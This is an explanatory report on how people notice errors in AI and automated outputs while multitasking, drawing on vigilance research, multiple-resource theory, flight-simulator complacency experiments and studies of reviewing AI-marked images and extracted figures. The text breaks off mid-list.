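# How people detect errors in AI outputs under divided attention, and which interface channels help

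## What it takes to notice a machine's error while doing something else

People who use AI systems have to find mistakes in what those systems write, label, recommend or do. They often have to do this under divided attention, which means attending to two or more tasks or sources at once. Long before today's AI systems existed, psychologists and engineers studied the same problem in radar operators, pilots, drivers and factory inspectors, who all had to spot rare faults among mostly normal events. Their work supplies most of the subject's vocabulary and much of the evidence about which senses can carry a warning to someone who is busy.

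Suppose a manager is on a conference call with an AI-written summary of a supplier's contract open on her screen. The summary lists a 30-day notice period instead of the contract's 90 days. She would probably notice the mismatch if she had the contract beside her and nothing else to do, but during the call she skims the summary, finds it fluent and plausible, and forwards it.

She could have caught that error by checking unprompted or by responding to a cue, which is a signal, such as a flash, tone or vibration, that something may need attention. A cue arrives through a channel, meaning sight, hearing or touch. She would have had to notice the cue, which she might not have done while a colleague was talking, and then understand it. A buzz at the wrist is useless to someone who has forgotten what it means, and an amber mark beside a paragraph does not show which number is wrong. Finally, she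 would have had to confirm the error by opening the contract and comparing the figures.

The wrong notice period was a silent error, one that triggers no alert or visible failure, so a person has to inspect the output to find it. Such errors are hard to spot in fluent text because a wrong number looks just like a right one.

### Measuring how well someone checks

The hit rate is the share of errors that a person reports. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that the person reports as errors. A hit rate means little without a false-alarm rate, because a reviewer who rejects every output has a 100% hit rate without distinguishing errors from correct outputs.

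Researchers combine the two numbers using signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions made on uncertain evidence. In this theory, sensitivity is how well a person tells errors from correct outputs, and the criterion is how much evidence the person needs before reporting an error. A person can miss a signal because of low sensitivity or a conservative criterion, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Academies chapter on monitoring.

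One way to picture this is to imagine that every output, right or wrong, arouses some amount of suspicion in the reviewer. Errors arouse more on average, but the two ranges overlap. The reviewer reports an error whenever suspicion passes a cutoff. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the average suspicion for errors and the average for correct outputs, in standard deviations:

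d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is about 0.84 and z(10%) is about −1.28. The false-alarm rate also determines where the cutoff sits relative to the average correct output. The numbers in this table are invented to show how the measures behave.

| Invented case | Hits | False alarms | d′ | Cutoff, in standard deviations above the average correct output |
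|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 80% | 10% | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| Second task, worse discrimination | 60% | 10% | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Second task, more reluctance to report | 60% | 3% | 2.1 | 1.9 |

Suppose a second task lowers a reviewer's hit rate from 80% to 60%. If her false alarm rate stays at 10%, she has become worse at telling good output from bad and needs clearer evidence or more time. If it drops from 10% to 3%, she can still tell them apart as well as before but wants more evidence before she speaks up, and may only need to be told that there is no penalty for raising a query. A study must report false alarms as well as hits to distinguish these cases.

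Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, a review of some 75 years of research on monitoring, point out that a person may simply stop attending for a while. During that time she makes no hits or false alarms, and her totals can look like a mixture of lower sensitivity and a stricter criterion. Suppose the invented reviewer with 80% hits and 10% false alarms misses a quarter of the outputs because she is talking. Her rates drop to 60% and 7.5%, and her d′ falls to about 1.7, even though she is as good as before at spotting errors in the outputs she looks at.

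### Why a second task interferes

People do worse on several tasks at once than on one, which *Individual Strategies of Response Organization in Multitasking Are Stable* calls "common ground in multitasking research". Researchers disagree about why, and the answer affects which channel a designer should use for a cue.

The best-known answer among engineers is multiple-resource theory. Wickens, in *Multiple Resources and Mental Workload*, a 2008 account of the theory by its main developer, describes four ways in which tasks can draw on separate mental resources:

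- Perceiving and thinking use different resources from choosing and carrying out an action.
- Spatial work uses different resources from verbal work.
- Hearing uses different resources from seeing.
- Within sight, focal vision, which people need for reading, is separate from the ambient vision that keeps a walker upright or a car in its lane.

The more two tasks differ on these dimensions, the less they should interfere. Wickens scores the expected interference by giving each task 0 points if it is automatic, 1 if it is easy and 2 if it is difficult, then adding a point for each dimension, out of four, on which the tasks compete. The total runs from 0 to 8.

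In an invented example, if the manager is reading a difficult document when an easy written warning appears in the margin, the two tasks would score 3 for demand and 4 for competing on all four dimensions, a total of 7. A spoken warning would score 5, because it would still compete for perception and language but not for sight. If she were instead listening hard on the conference call, the spoken warning would score 6, because it would also compete with her colleague's voice for hearing, and the written one would score 5. On this theory, the best channel depends on what the other task is already using.

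Horrey and Wickens tested the model in a driving simulator, where people watched for road hazards rather than AI errors. Drivers covered three kinds of road while doing a second task presented by sound, on a head-up display or on a lower screen. The model accounted for 98% of the variation in how drivers responded to unexpected hazards and 92% of the variation in second-task performance. Those figures are high, but they describe only nine combinations of road and display, and one of the testers was the theory's author. The model failed to predict lane keeping. Drivers put that task ahead of the others, and ambient vision let them stay in the lane while looking down. Wickens adds that the model's scores only rank designs against each other, so designers cannot use them to judge whether performance will be good enough.

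This model did not include touch, which Wickens listed in 2008 among the additions still to be made. A natural extension of the theory is that a vibration would interfere little with reading or listening, but experiments need to confirm this.

The rival view is that all tasks share one central limit. Wickens traces one version to Daniel Kahneman, who in 1973 described a general pool of mental effort, in which effort spent on one task is unavailable to others. Another version, from Harold Pashler, puts the limit at the point where a person selects a response. People may take in a tone and a sentence together, but they decide what to do about them largely one at a time. If that is right, a new channel can help someone notice a cue, but she may still have to finish another decision before she can work out what the cue means and whether the output is wrong.

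The camps disagree less than it seems. *Sensory modality and information domain contribute jointly to dual-task interference* describes multiple-resource theory as including a shared general pool alongside the specific ones, and reports that Wickens accepts that a visual task and an auditory task still compete for some perceptual resources. *Brain activity during divided and selective attention* tested people without any AI involved, asking them to judge whether sentences made sense. They made significantly more errors when judging a spoken and a written sentence at once than when judging one alone. This is weak evidence against multiple-resource theory, because both tasks were verbal and the theory predicts interference there too. But it does count against the idea that presenting a cue by sound instead of sight eliminates interference.

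Some critics doubt that "resources" explain much. *Atypical resource allocation may contribute to many aspects of autism* sets out two of their objections. The by-products of one task may garble another, as when someone tries to remember one number while reading out a different one, and people may be switching rapidly between tasks when they seem to be doing both. If people are switching, an alert would need to trigger a switch at the right moment, and a cue that they could process in the background without switching would achieve very little.

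### Load and salience

Perceptual load is the amount of perceptual processing that a task demands. Reading dense text has a higher perceptual load than watching a progress bar. According to load theory, a demanding task uses up perceptual capacity that would otherwise go to other things, so people stop registering events outside the task, even without deciding to ignore them.

*Auditory Stimulus Detection Partially Depends on Visuospatial Attentional Resources* describes a related experiment with simple signals and an imposed second task. People tracked moving objects on a screen while trying to detect a visual signal or a sound. Tracking raised the detection threshold for both, so a stimulus had to be stronger for people to notice it. Detecting visual signals also made tracking worse, but detecting sounds did not. That difference is what Wickens would expect, while the higher threshold for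 sounds fits the other theory. Under heavy enough load, people may fail to hear or feel even a clear signal.

Salience is how strongly a signal stands out from its surroundings and draws attention. *Vigilance and Target Detection* collects evidence that people detect stronger and longer signals more often, though the benefit of extra duration levels off at about four seconds. In one experiment, researchers abruptly raised the strength of the sound signals halfway through a session, and detection improved for the rest of it. People do worse when they cannot predict when or where on the display a signal will appear, and they drift towards watching the places where signals have been most likely.

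Designers can make a cue as salient as they like, but usually not the error itself. A wrong notice period looks much like a correct one, and a reader has little idea when or where in a ten-page summary the next mistake will come. Most of what researchers know about salience therefore applies to alerts about errors, and only a little of it to errors that a reader must find unaided.

How well people watch for a signal also depends on which sense receives it. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reviews experiments in which listeners were generally more accurate, and steadier over time, than people who watched a display or waited for a touch on the skin. Sound seems to have this advantage partly because people can hear it wherever they are looking. When experimenters made sure that viewers could not avoid seeing the display, the viewers did as well as listeners. People did better still when the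 same signal came by sight and sound at once, which is called a redundant cue.

### Long watches

Even without a second task, people get worse at finding rare signals the longer they watch for them. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement and date its study to the Second World War, when the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines.

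Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes a test that Mackworth published in 1948, in which people watched a six-inch pointer move around a plain white surface, one equal step every second. Now and then the pointer skipped a step, and they had to report it. Shalev puts the rate at 12 skips in 20 minutes and io9's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock* puts it at about 12 per half-hour, so at most one movement in a hundred was a skip. Anybody paying attention could see a skip. Some people watched for one hour, some for two, and others for two half-hour sessions with a half-hour break between them.

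Performance dropped after the first half-hour and stayed low. Shalev calls the decline drastic, while *Vigilance and Target Detection* puts it at about 10 percent in the first 30 minutes, with a slower decline after that. A break fully restored performance. Later research suggests that at least half of the final loss occurs within the first 15 minutes.

Mackworth also ran two conditions with a second task. In one, people watched the clock while waiting for instructions by telephone. Waiting for the call made them worse overall, although they had nothing else to do until the phone rang. When the call came after an hour, urging them to try harder, they improved sharply. In the other condition, a second board showed an aircraft that entered a supposed danger zone after an hour. The experimenters had told people to be on high alert at that point, but this made no difference. Klein and Feltmate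 interpret the results as showing that a salient interruption, a rest or feedback on performance can reduce the decrement, while exhortation does nothing. The phone call, too, probably helped more by interrupting people than by urging them to try harder.

The Klein and Feltmate review shows how long researchers have disagreed about exactly what declines. In the 1960s, Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found that watchers became more reluctant to report signals but remained just as able to tell them apart. Jane Mackworth and her colleague Taylor found that decade that the ability itself fell. A later meta-analysis of 42 studies found a loss of sensitivity in the great majority of the conditions it covered.

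Thomson and colleagues replied that this loss of sensitivity could be an artefact. Watchers in most experiments make almost no false alarms. If they grow more cautious, their hits fall but their false alarms barely can, so the calculated d′ drops even if their sensitivity hasn't changed. Thomson's team had people watch a stream of words for four-legged animals. For one group they added decoys, animals without four legs, which drew a fair number of false alarms. When the researchers compared responses to targets and decoys alone, they still found that people grew more reluctant to respond, but they found no loss of sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate accept that the artefact is real but think that dismissing every loss of sensitivity goes too far.

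Researchers also disagree about why vigilance declines. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) sorts the explanations into overload and underload. Overload theorists say that watching is hard work and drains limited mental resources. The decline is often steeper when the task is more demanding or the watcher is short of sleep, and people describe these supposedly dull tasks as tiring and stressful. Underload theorists say that watching is boring and the mind wanders. They can point to studies in which people did better when the task was more engaging. A historical paper from the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit in Cambridge describes one such study from 1959, in which Bakan found that watchers missed fewer signals when he gave them an extra task.

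That last result conflicts with the simple claim that a second task hurts detection. The findings could be reconciled if performance peaks at a moderate workload. Hemmerich and colleagues cite an experiment in which performance declined under low and high mental load and held steady in between, though the pattern has not always replicated. Other theorists think that people keep their mental resources but direct them away from monitoring once something else seems more worthwhile.

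In *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*, Rann and Almor (2025) had 123 people across two experiments pick out targets while doing a driving-based tracking task for about 12 minutes. The targets were simple signals rather than AI outputs. Performance began to decline at different times on different measures, especially when targets came quickly, and Rann and Almor concluded that overload, underload and shifting priorities all contributed. They did not set out to measure the effect of adding the second task. Everyone did the target task alone first and both tasks afterwards, so practice and time could explain any difference between the sessions.

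If both mechanisms are real, a manager checking a summary during a call is probably closer to overload, and someone monitoring a reliable system all afternoon is closer to underload. It is uncertain how well the laboratory curve applies to either case. Hemmerich and colleagues note that it describes groups well but individuals poorly, and that a study of people reading mammograms found no decline in sensitivity. They also cite studies of automated driving and surveillance in which detection worsened over time. Switching from visual signals to sounds or vibrations does not avoid the problem, since researchers have found the decline with all three.

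### Errors that no cue reaches

An interface channel acts mainly on one step, the noticing of a cue. Some arithmetic shows how much that can be worth. Suppose a batch of AI output contains 100 errors and a detector, a separate program that looks for suspect passages, flags 60 of them. Suppose too that people notice 80% of the flags and correctly diagnose 90% of the ones they notice. These figures are again invented. The flagged catches come to:

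60 × 0.80 × 0.90 ≈ 43

Now replace the small mark in the margin with something hard to miss, so that people notice 99% of flags:

60 × 0.99 × 0.90 ≈ 53

Ten more catches is a real gain, and it is nearly all that any channel could deliver, because perfect noticing would give 54. The other 40 errors are silent. No tone or vibration can announce them, since the detector never picked them out, and catching them depends on unaided inspection. A better detector with the old, easily missed mark would do about as well as the better cue: with 75 errors flagged, people would catch 54. (The sums leave out flags on passages that were correct, which cost time and could teach people to ignore the alert.)

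The two routes also affect each other. If people inspect the unflagged output carefully enough to find half of the silent errors, or 20, they catch 63 errors in total with the old cue and 73 with the better one. But a prominent alert may encourage automation bias, which is following an automated recommendation, or the absence of one, instead of checking for oneself. A related habit, automation complacency, is checking a system too little because it has usually been right. If people begin to treat unflagged passages as safe and find only a quarter of the silent errors, the total with the better cue falls back to 63.

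## Missed automation failures in a flight-simulator multitasking test

In the early 1990s, psychologists began to measure automation complacency by giving people a simple flight simulator with several jobs on the screen, automating one of them and then making the automation fail. The participants backed up a scripted software routine that watched engine gauges, rather than an AI. But like the manager with the contract summary, they had to catch an automatic system's silent errors while keeping up with other work.

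### Four tasks on one screen

The simulator is the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, which Comstock and Arnegard described in a NASA memorandum in 1992. It runs on an ordinary computer. Gaillet, Suied and colleagues (2025), in *Auditory–tactile presentation accelerates target detection in a multitasking situation*, used the battery to keep people busy while testing sounds and a vibrating belt, and they describe the four tasks in the current open-source version:

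- **Tracking.** A cursor keeps drifting, and the person holds it in the centre of a target with a joystick. This task never lets up.
- **System monitoring.** The person watches four gauges and two lights, and presses the matching key when a pointer strays, one light goes out or the other turns red.
- **Communications.** Radio messages arrive, and the person retunes the radio when a message begins with the right call sign. All other messages are distractions.
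- **Resource management.** The person keeps two tanks near a target level by switching pumps on and off. The pumps break down at random.

The test is difficult because of its pace, not because any single task is hard. In a run of just over five minutes, Gaillet and colleagues presented 17 gauge or light failures, 14 radio messages and 15 pump failures, or about one event every seven seconds, while participants also did the tracking task.

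To study complacency, researchers give the monitoring task to an automated routine that detects malfunctions, and ask the person to back it up. The routine is designed to miss some malfunctions, which the person has to spot on the gauge. The routine's reliability is the percentage of malfunctions it detects.

### The 1993 experiment

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) presented what they called the first empirical evidence that complacency affects performance. Forty people completed four half-hour sessions, performing a tracking task and managing fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the gauges. The routine's reliability stayed constant, either low or high, for some participants and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others.

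After about 20 minutes, people were substantially worse at detecting the automation's failures if its reliability was constant than if it varied. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, and it made no difference whether reliability was constant or varied.

*The Adaptive Function allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program* (Morrison, 1993) collects papers from a US Navy research programme, including two from Parasuraman's laboratory that measured how well people detected malfunctions with and without automation. People caught about 75% of malfunctions when they monitored the gauges themselves. When an automated routine monitored the gauges, people caught about 32% of the malfunctions it missed.

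That comparison is not quite like for like, because people working by hand had to find every malfunction, while people with automation had to find only those the routine missed. Those were rarer, and people tend to miss rare signals. But rarity can't be the whole explanation, because people backing up the same kind of routine did well when they had nothing else to do. The second task seems to have been essential to the effect. The two papers also report hit rates without false-alarm rates, so they do not show whether people became less sensitive to malfunctions or stricter about reporting them.

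The people in the main experiment were not pilots, so the researchers also tested eight experienced pilots against twelve nonpilots. The pilots' hit rate fell from about 70% by hand to about 55% under automation. The researchers emphasised that pilots showed the same pattern as nonpilots, but the pilots' drop was much smaller than the nonpilots' drop of more than 40 points. Eight pilots are too small a sample to estimate how much protection expertise gives.

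Also in 1993, May and colleagues varied the automation's reliability. People caught more of its failures when it failed more often, but even with quite unreliable automation, they did worse than people who monitored by hand.

More recently, Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*, compared how well people detect two kinds of automation failure, misses and false alarms. The 96 participants supervised several displays with simulated automation that was 70%, 85% or 95% reliable, and each person worked under both low and high workload. They failed to detect the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms, probably because a false alarm gives people something to look at and a miss gives no prompt. They also detected fewer automation failures when the workload was high. A silent error in AI output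 is more like a miss than a false alarm.

### Failing to look, or looking without seeing

Someone who misses a faulty gauge may never have looked at it, or may have looked straight at it while thinking about the fuel tanks. A cue that draws the eyes to the gauge would help in the first case but might do little in the second.

Researchers record eye movements because hit rates can't separate missed failures that a person never looked at from those she looked at without responding. Eye tracking separates them imperfectly, because it records where the eyes point but not what the person took in. She may also notice something in her peripheral vision.

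People with no other task spotted nearly all the failures, which suggests that a stray pointer is easy to see with full attention. Many of the misses under load therefore probably came from looking too seldom, though this evidence is indirect. Some could still have come from looking at the pointer without noticing that it had strayed, as load theory would predict.

In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey argue that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with an automated one and the person shifts attention to the manual ones. They treat complacency and automation bias as overlapping results of the same process, which depends on the person, the situation and the automation. A complacent operator may be working very hard on another task, so complacency need not be a character flaw or a general state of relaxation.

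This fits the 1993 results well. It also fits another experiment in Morrison's collection, in which people improved at tracking and fuel management by about a quarter of a standard deviation when a routine took over the gauges for short periods. This improvement only weakly supports the theory, because almost any theory predicts that people will do better at two tasks than at three.

### Can it be sensible not to look?

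If complacency is a way of dividing attention, it may be a sensible one. A person with four tasks has to neglect something, and a gauge that an automatic system nearly always handles correctly is a reasonable choice. Neville Moray, an engineering psychologist, made this objection for years. In a passage from 2000, quoted in the aviation-safety consultancy Aerossurance's article *Complacency*, he and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued that calling the behaviour complacency blames operators for missing signals when it "may rather be the fault of poor systems design".

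An example with invented numbers shows why the objection has force. Suppose the routine catches 80 of every 100 malfunctions and the person catches 32% of the other 20, or about 6. Together they catch 86, which is more than the 75 she would catch by hand, and she has more attention left for flying. But they would catch 95 if she still caught 75% of the malfunctions the routine missed.

Researchers saw this kind of gain in an experiment with alarm systems that were prone to misses. All four groups with an alarm did better than a group without one. However, the group with the least reliable alarm needed extra attentional effort to benefit from it and did relatively worse on another task.

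Whether the person should look at the gauge more often depends on how much each glance hurts her tracking and how often the gauge fails. Suppose that a failed gauge stays wrong for 10 seconds, that catching it earns 100 points, and that she loses 1 point of tracking score per glance. A glance every 10 seconds will catch every failure. If one failure comes every four minutes, she loses 24 points to gain 100. If one comes every half-hour, she loses 180 points to gain 100 and would do better to ignore the gauge. Glancing half as often wouldn't help in the second case, because she would lose half as many points but also catch half as many failures.

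So a missed failure does not prove that somebody was negligent. She may have missed it while following the best available policy. On these numbers the best policy also doesn't slide gradually with reliability. It stays at one glance every 10 seconds until failures become rarer than about one in 17 minutes, and then drops to nothing. (Real tasks are less tidy, since a glance in a quiet moment costs almost nothing and one during a difficult manoeuvre costs a lot.)

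*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, by Bagheri and Jamieson, applied the same kind of reasoning to a multitask flight simulation. They worked out how often a person should look at each task, penalized departures from that ideal, and applied the model to previously reported data. In their model, too, the best strategy did not depend on how reliable the automation was.

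People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored in a more costly way than the model recommended, so they were not allocating their attention perfectly. But their monitoring became more efficient over time. If they had been growing complacent, it should have become less efficient as their trust in the automation grew. Bagheri and Jamieson concluded that this improvement was inconsistent with complacency causing the poor monitoring. Their conclusion depends on the costs in the model being close to the ones that mattered to the participants, which is hard to verify from behaviour alone.

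Even a perfectly rational operator has to judge the system's reliability from the failures she notices, and she misses most of the silent ones. When the routine catches 80 of 100 malfunctions, she notices about 6 of the 20 it misses. Unless somebody tells her about the other 14, she will conclude that the routine caught 80 out of 86, or about 93%. Her checking would be sensible if that were true, but she will check less than she should. *The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability*, a 2026 paper in *Human Factors*, tests how well users estimate a decision aid's reliability as they gain experience with it and as its errors become more or less obvious.

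To tell complacency from rational sampling, an experimenter would have to fix the stakes of each task and tell people what they are, ask people how reliable they think the automation is, and record where they look. An operator is complacent if she checks the automation less often than her beliefs and the stakes justify. If she checks as often as they justify but her beliefs are wrong, she needs better information about failures rather than a reminder to be careful. The experimenter could also raise the penalty for missing a failure partway through the test. A rational operator would then check more often, while a complacent one might not.

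Asking people about their attitudes is a poor substitute for measuring how often they check automation. MITRE's *Lessons Lost* (2021) describes a 2001 experiment in which Prinzel and colleagues had 40 undergraduates rate 20 statements from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree" and then split them at the median into high and low complacency groups. Such a score may help predict who will monitor badly, but it only measures an opinion about automation. The same caution applies to trust. *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (Bailey and Scerbo, 2007) found that people who trusted a system more tended to monitor it less effectively. This could reflect complacency or a rational response to a system that had earned their trust.

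### What improved detection

People in the 1993 experiment caught more failures when the automated routine alternated between periods of high and low reliability. An unstable system gives its operator a reason to keep checking, and the less reliable periods give practice at seeing failures. Employers wouldn't make a useful system less reliable to get this benefit, but they might get part of it by planting known errors and telling people afterwards which ones they missed. That feedback would also correct people's inflated estimates of the system's reliability. These experiments did not test this approach.

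One study in Morrison's collection tested a periodic return to manual control, with 18 nonpilots doing the flight tasks for three half-hour sessions. For a control group, the automated routine monitored the gauges throughout. A second group took over the gauges for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. People in a third group took over only if their earlier monitoring had fallen short of a criterion.

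All three groups caught only about 35% of the routine's failures during the first 40 minutes under automation. After the ten minutes of manual control, the two groups that could take over averaged about 62%, and both did better than the control group. Whether the timing was fixed or depended on performance made little difference. Experienced pilots also improved.

The benefit faded as the automated period went on. In a follow-up, people took back control of the gauges once in the second session and once in the third, and their detection stayed better than before the first switch. The researchers suggested that designers could choose how often to return control based on the detection rate they need.

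It is less clear why a period of manual control helps. Taking over may remind people what a failing gauge looks like and how common malfunctions are. It may also break up a monotonous job, as the telephone call did for the people watching Mackworth's clock. The researchers compared the ten minutes of manual control only with uninterrupted automation. A group that rested or did an unrelated task for those ten minutes would have helped to separate the explanations. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* treats the effect of intermittently returning control as empirically well understood but lacking a strong psychological theory, and offers a computational model to fill that gap.

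Switching control too often can also hurt performance. In another of the Navy-funded experiments, either the person or the computer turned on automatic tracking for two minutes at a time, between three and ten times in a 20-minute session. Performance was worse in sessions with more switches, though slightly less so when people controlled the switching themselves. These results were preliminary, and people who chose when to switch may have turned on automatic tracking more often because they were already struggling.

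### From a gauge to a sentence

The gauge task resembles checking AI output during other work. In both, the system handles most items correctly and gives no alert when it fails, and the person has a reason to attend to something else. People who easily spot errors when monitoring is their only job may miss most of them when it is one of three jobs, and this is the finding most likely to carry over to checking AI output.

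A wrong sentence is harder to detect than a stray gauge pointer, which people can see is out of place at a glance. The manager could read the wrong notice period carefully and find nothing odd unless she opened the contract. We therefore can't use the good single-task performance in the simulator to predict how well people would check text with their full attention. A wrong label on a clear photograph is more like the gauge, because people can quickly compare the label with the picture beside it.

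The two kinds of failure also differ in the information the person receives. When the routine missed a malfunction, it did nothing, and the gauge still showed the true reading. An AI system that writes a wrong figure presents false information confidently. In other experiments with a fault-diagnosis aid, wrong advice reduced people's accuracy much more than losing the aid did. The gauge experiments may therefore understate the danger of fluently written errors.

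Text has one advantage: it remains available. A gauge failure in the simulator comes and goes while the person is busy with the fuel, but the manager can return to the summary after her call. The simulator results therefore apply most directly to people who have to approve or act on AI output while still doing the other task.

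## Checking AI labels and text on a screen

People miss many errors in AI output on a screen even when they have nothing else to do. Most experiments in this section imposed no second task, so they probably show roughly the best a busier person could do. Most also used a simulated AI so that the experimenters could write the wrong answers themselves, know exactly how many there were, and make them comparable with the right ones.

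### Searching with and without marks

*Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues, 2024) reports five online experiments built on a standard laboratory search task. Each picture showed ten shapes on a cloudy background. In 60% of the pictures, one shape was the target, a T with a centred crossbar. All the other shapes, which the researchers called Ls, had an off-centre crossbar. People judged 120 pictures by clicking "Target Present" or "Target Absent", and got no feedback.

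In the first experiment, 37 people searched without help. They found about 74% of the Ts.

In the other four experiments, a blue box surrounded the shape that a machine-learning model had supposedly identified as a T. The researchers had placed the boxes themselves and told people that the boxes might sometimes be wrong. Some pictures had a T but no box (a missed T). Some had a box around an L and no T (a false box). In others, the box was around an L and the T was elsewhere (a misplaced box).

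In the second experiment, 208 people worked with boxes that were correct on 50% to 95% of the pictures. The table shows the results for three of the six accuracy levels and for the people who had no boxes.

| Accuracy of the boxes | Pictures judged correctly | False boxes caught | Missed Ts found |
|---|---|---|---|
| No boxes | 80% | – | 74% (all Ts) |
| 70% | 91% | 94% | 66% |
| 80% | 93% | 97% | 67% |
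| 90% | 96% | 89% | 52% |

The boxes helped a lot overall. An unaided person found about 53 of the 72 Ts in each set of pictures. Even boxes that were right only half the time raised accuracy to 87%. Boxes that were 90% accurate marked 64 of the 72 Ts correctly, and people accepted nearly all of those.

But people were worse at finding the Ts that the boxes missed than they would have been without boxes. Weaker participants can't explain this, since the second experiment admitted only workers with a record of high-quality work and the first did not. The third experiment dropped that requirement, and the gap was larger. When every error was a missed T, people found 48% of the missed Ts with boxes that were 70% accurate and 37% with boxes that were 90% accurate.

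A box draws the eye and usually ends the search, since the person can answer once she sees that the boxed shape is a T. A missing box suggests that there is no T, but she has to inspect ten shapes to confirm this, and it is tempting to stop early. Matzen and colleagues point to earlier research on mammograms that found the same pattern, in which correct computer marks helped readers, but readers were very likely to miss a cancer that the computer left unmarked.

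Response times in the third experiment suggest why people missed the AI's errors. People who wrongly accepted a false box answered faster than those who rejected it, so they had probably not looked properly at the shape inside. People who overlooked a missed T took about as long as those who found it, which suggests that they searched but failed to see it. The same distinction between not looking and looking without seeing came up with the flight simulator, but here the researchers inferred it from response times rather than eye tracking.

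People also varied widely around these averages. Among those who saw false boxes but no other type of error, five people accepted nearly all of the false boxes when the AI was 70% accurate. At 90% accuracy, eleven people did, or about a third of the group. Most of the others caught most or all of the false boxes.

Misplaced boxes are harder to interpret, because someone who accepts the box without looking will answer "Target Present" and be right by luck. This probably happened, since correct answers came faster than incorrect ones when the boxes were 90% accurate. A radiologist who accepted a misplaced box without looking would report a cancer in the wrong place.

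### Why people miss rare errors

Psychologists have repeatedly found that people miss a target more often when it is rare. Ts were common in these experiments overall but uncommon in pictures without a box. In the second experiment, every set had 48 pictures without a box. Of these, 12 contained a T when the boxes were 70% accurate, 4 when they were 90% accurate, and 2 when they were 95% accurate.

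One common explanation is that people give up sooner when searching rarely pays off. Another is that they want more evidence before reporting something unusual, which in signal detection terms is a stricter criterion. Some arithmetic shows how strong the second effect could be. Suppose a reviewer has a sensitivity, d′, of 2 and wants to make as few mistakes as possible, counting a missed error and a false alarm as equally bad. If p is the share of outputs that are wrong, her best cutoff is:

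cutoff = d′/2 + ln((1 − p)/p)/d′

The cutoff is again in standard deviations above the average correct output. These are the results for three invented AI systems:

| Share of outputs that are wrong | Best cutoff | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 84% | 16% |
| 10% | 2.1 | 46% | 2% |
| 2% | 2.9 | 17% | 0.2% |

The reviewer is equally good at telling right from wrong in all three rows. Her hit rate falls only because a suspicion is more likely to be a false alarm when errors are rare. Improving the AI still helps, but the errors she misses fall by a smaller proportion than the errors the AI makes. If the AI's error rate dropped from 10% to 2%, it would make a fifth as many errors, but she would still miss about a third as many, or about 17 per 1,000 outputs instead of 54.

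If a missed error is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the reviewer's best cutoff for the system with a 10% error rate returns to 1.0, and she catches 84% of the errors. So an employer who considers missed errors much worse than false alarms should tell reviewers that.

The evidence that more accurate boxes made people worse at catching errors is mixed. In the second experiment, people caught significantly fewer false boxes at 95% accuracy than at 50%. In the third, when two-thirds of the errors were missed Ts, people found 46% of the missed Ts at 70% accuracy and 26% at 90%. But in the last two experiments, the share of missed Ts that people found did not fall as accuracy rose, and in the fifth, people caught more false boxes when the boxes were more accurate. These figures are noisy because a person working with 90% accurate boxes often saw only four errors of each type.

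The mix of errors also affected detection. With 90% accurate boxes, people caught 89% of the false boxes when those made up two-thirds of the errors, but only 50% when they made up one-third. They also tended to find more of the missed Ts when false boxes were common, though that difference was not statistically significant. Easy errors may remind people that the system is fallible, which slightly supports the idea of planting known errors to keep reviewers alert.

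Among people whose boxes were right only half the time, those who overestimated that accuracy did worse when the boxes were wrong. They answered correctly on 67% of those pictures, compared with 85% for people who estimated the accuracy correctly. They may have trusted the boxes too much and searched less, or the errors they missed may have inflated their estimates.

### Instructions and warnings

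The fourth experiment tested whether instructions could get people to pay more attention to the unmarked pictures. Some people read that correctly identifying the pictures *without* a T was the most important part of the task. With boxes that were 70% accurate, they found 51% of the missed Ts, compared with 28% for people told that all pictures mattered equally. The advantage was smaller with more accurate boxes. People who read this instruction also spent longer on the pictures without a T.

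In the fifth experiment, Matzen and colleagues warned people about the model's errors. A warning about one type of error did not help people catch that type. People given a general warning to watch for model errors caught more false boxes and more missed Ts than those asked only to classify everything accurately. However, they still caught no more than 41% of the missed Ts at any accuracy level.

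Kunar and Watson found something similar in 2023 with computer marks meant to point out cancer. Warning people that the marks might lead them to miss a cancer had little effect, but telling them not to use the marks improved their performance when the marks were wrong.

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, got more encouraging results from warnings. In three experiments, people classified images of fictitious tissue samples with advice from a simulated AI that made systematic errors. People followed less of the wrong advice if they had read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time than if they had read that it was right 80% of the time. A general warning about errors and bias also helped. But in the third experiment, even people who had been warned made more errors with AI advice than people who classified the samples alone.

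Vicente and Matute found no significant difference between false positives and false negatives, whereas Matzen and colleagues found missed targets much harder to catch than false ones. The difference between the tasks probably explains this. Someone judging a tissue sample looks at the same image whichever way the AI is wrong. In the search task, a false box showed people where to look, but they had to search the image for a missed T. Similarly, a reader has to search the source document to discover that an AI summary left out a sentence.

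### Checking figures that an AI extracted

In *Bias in the Loop* (2025; final version in the *Harvard Data Science Review*, April 2026), Beck, Eckman and colleagues gave 2,784 people in the United States a task closer to office work. Each person saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Above each table was a claim such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and the person had to decide whether it was correct. The researchers wrote the claims but modelled the wrong ones on errors language models had made on the same kind of table. People had the source on the same screen and no second task.

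The researchers varied three things:

- **Effort.** Half the people who flagged a figure as wrong also had to type in the correct one.
- **First impressions.** The first three claims were either all right or all wrong.
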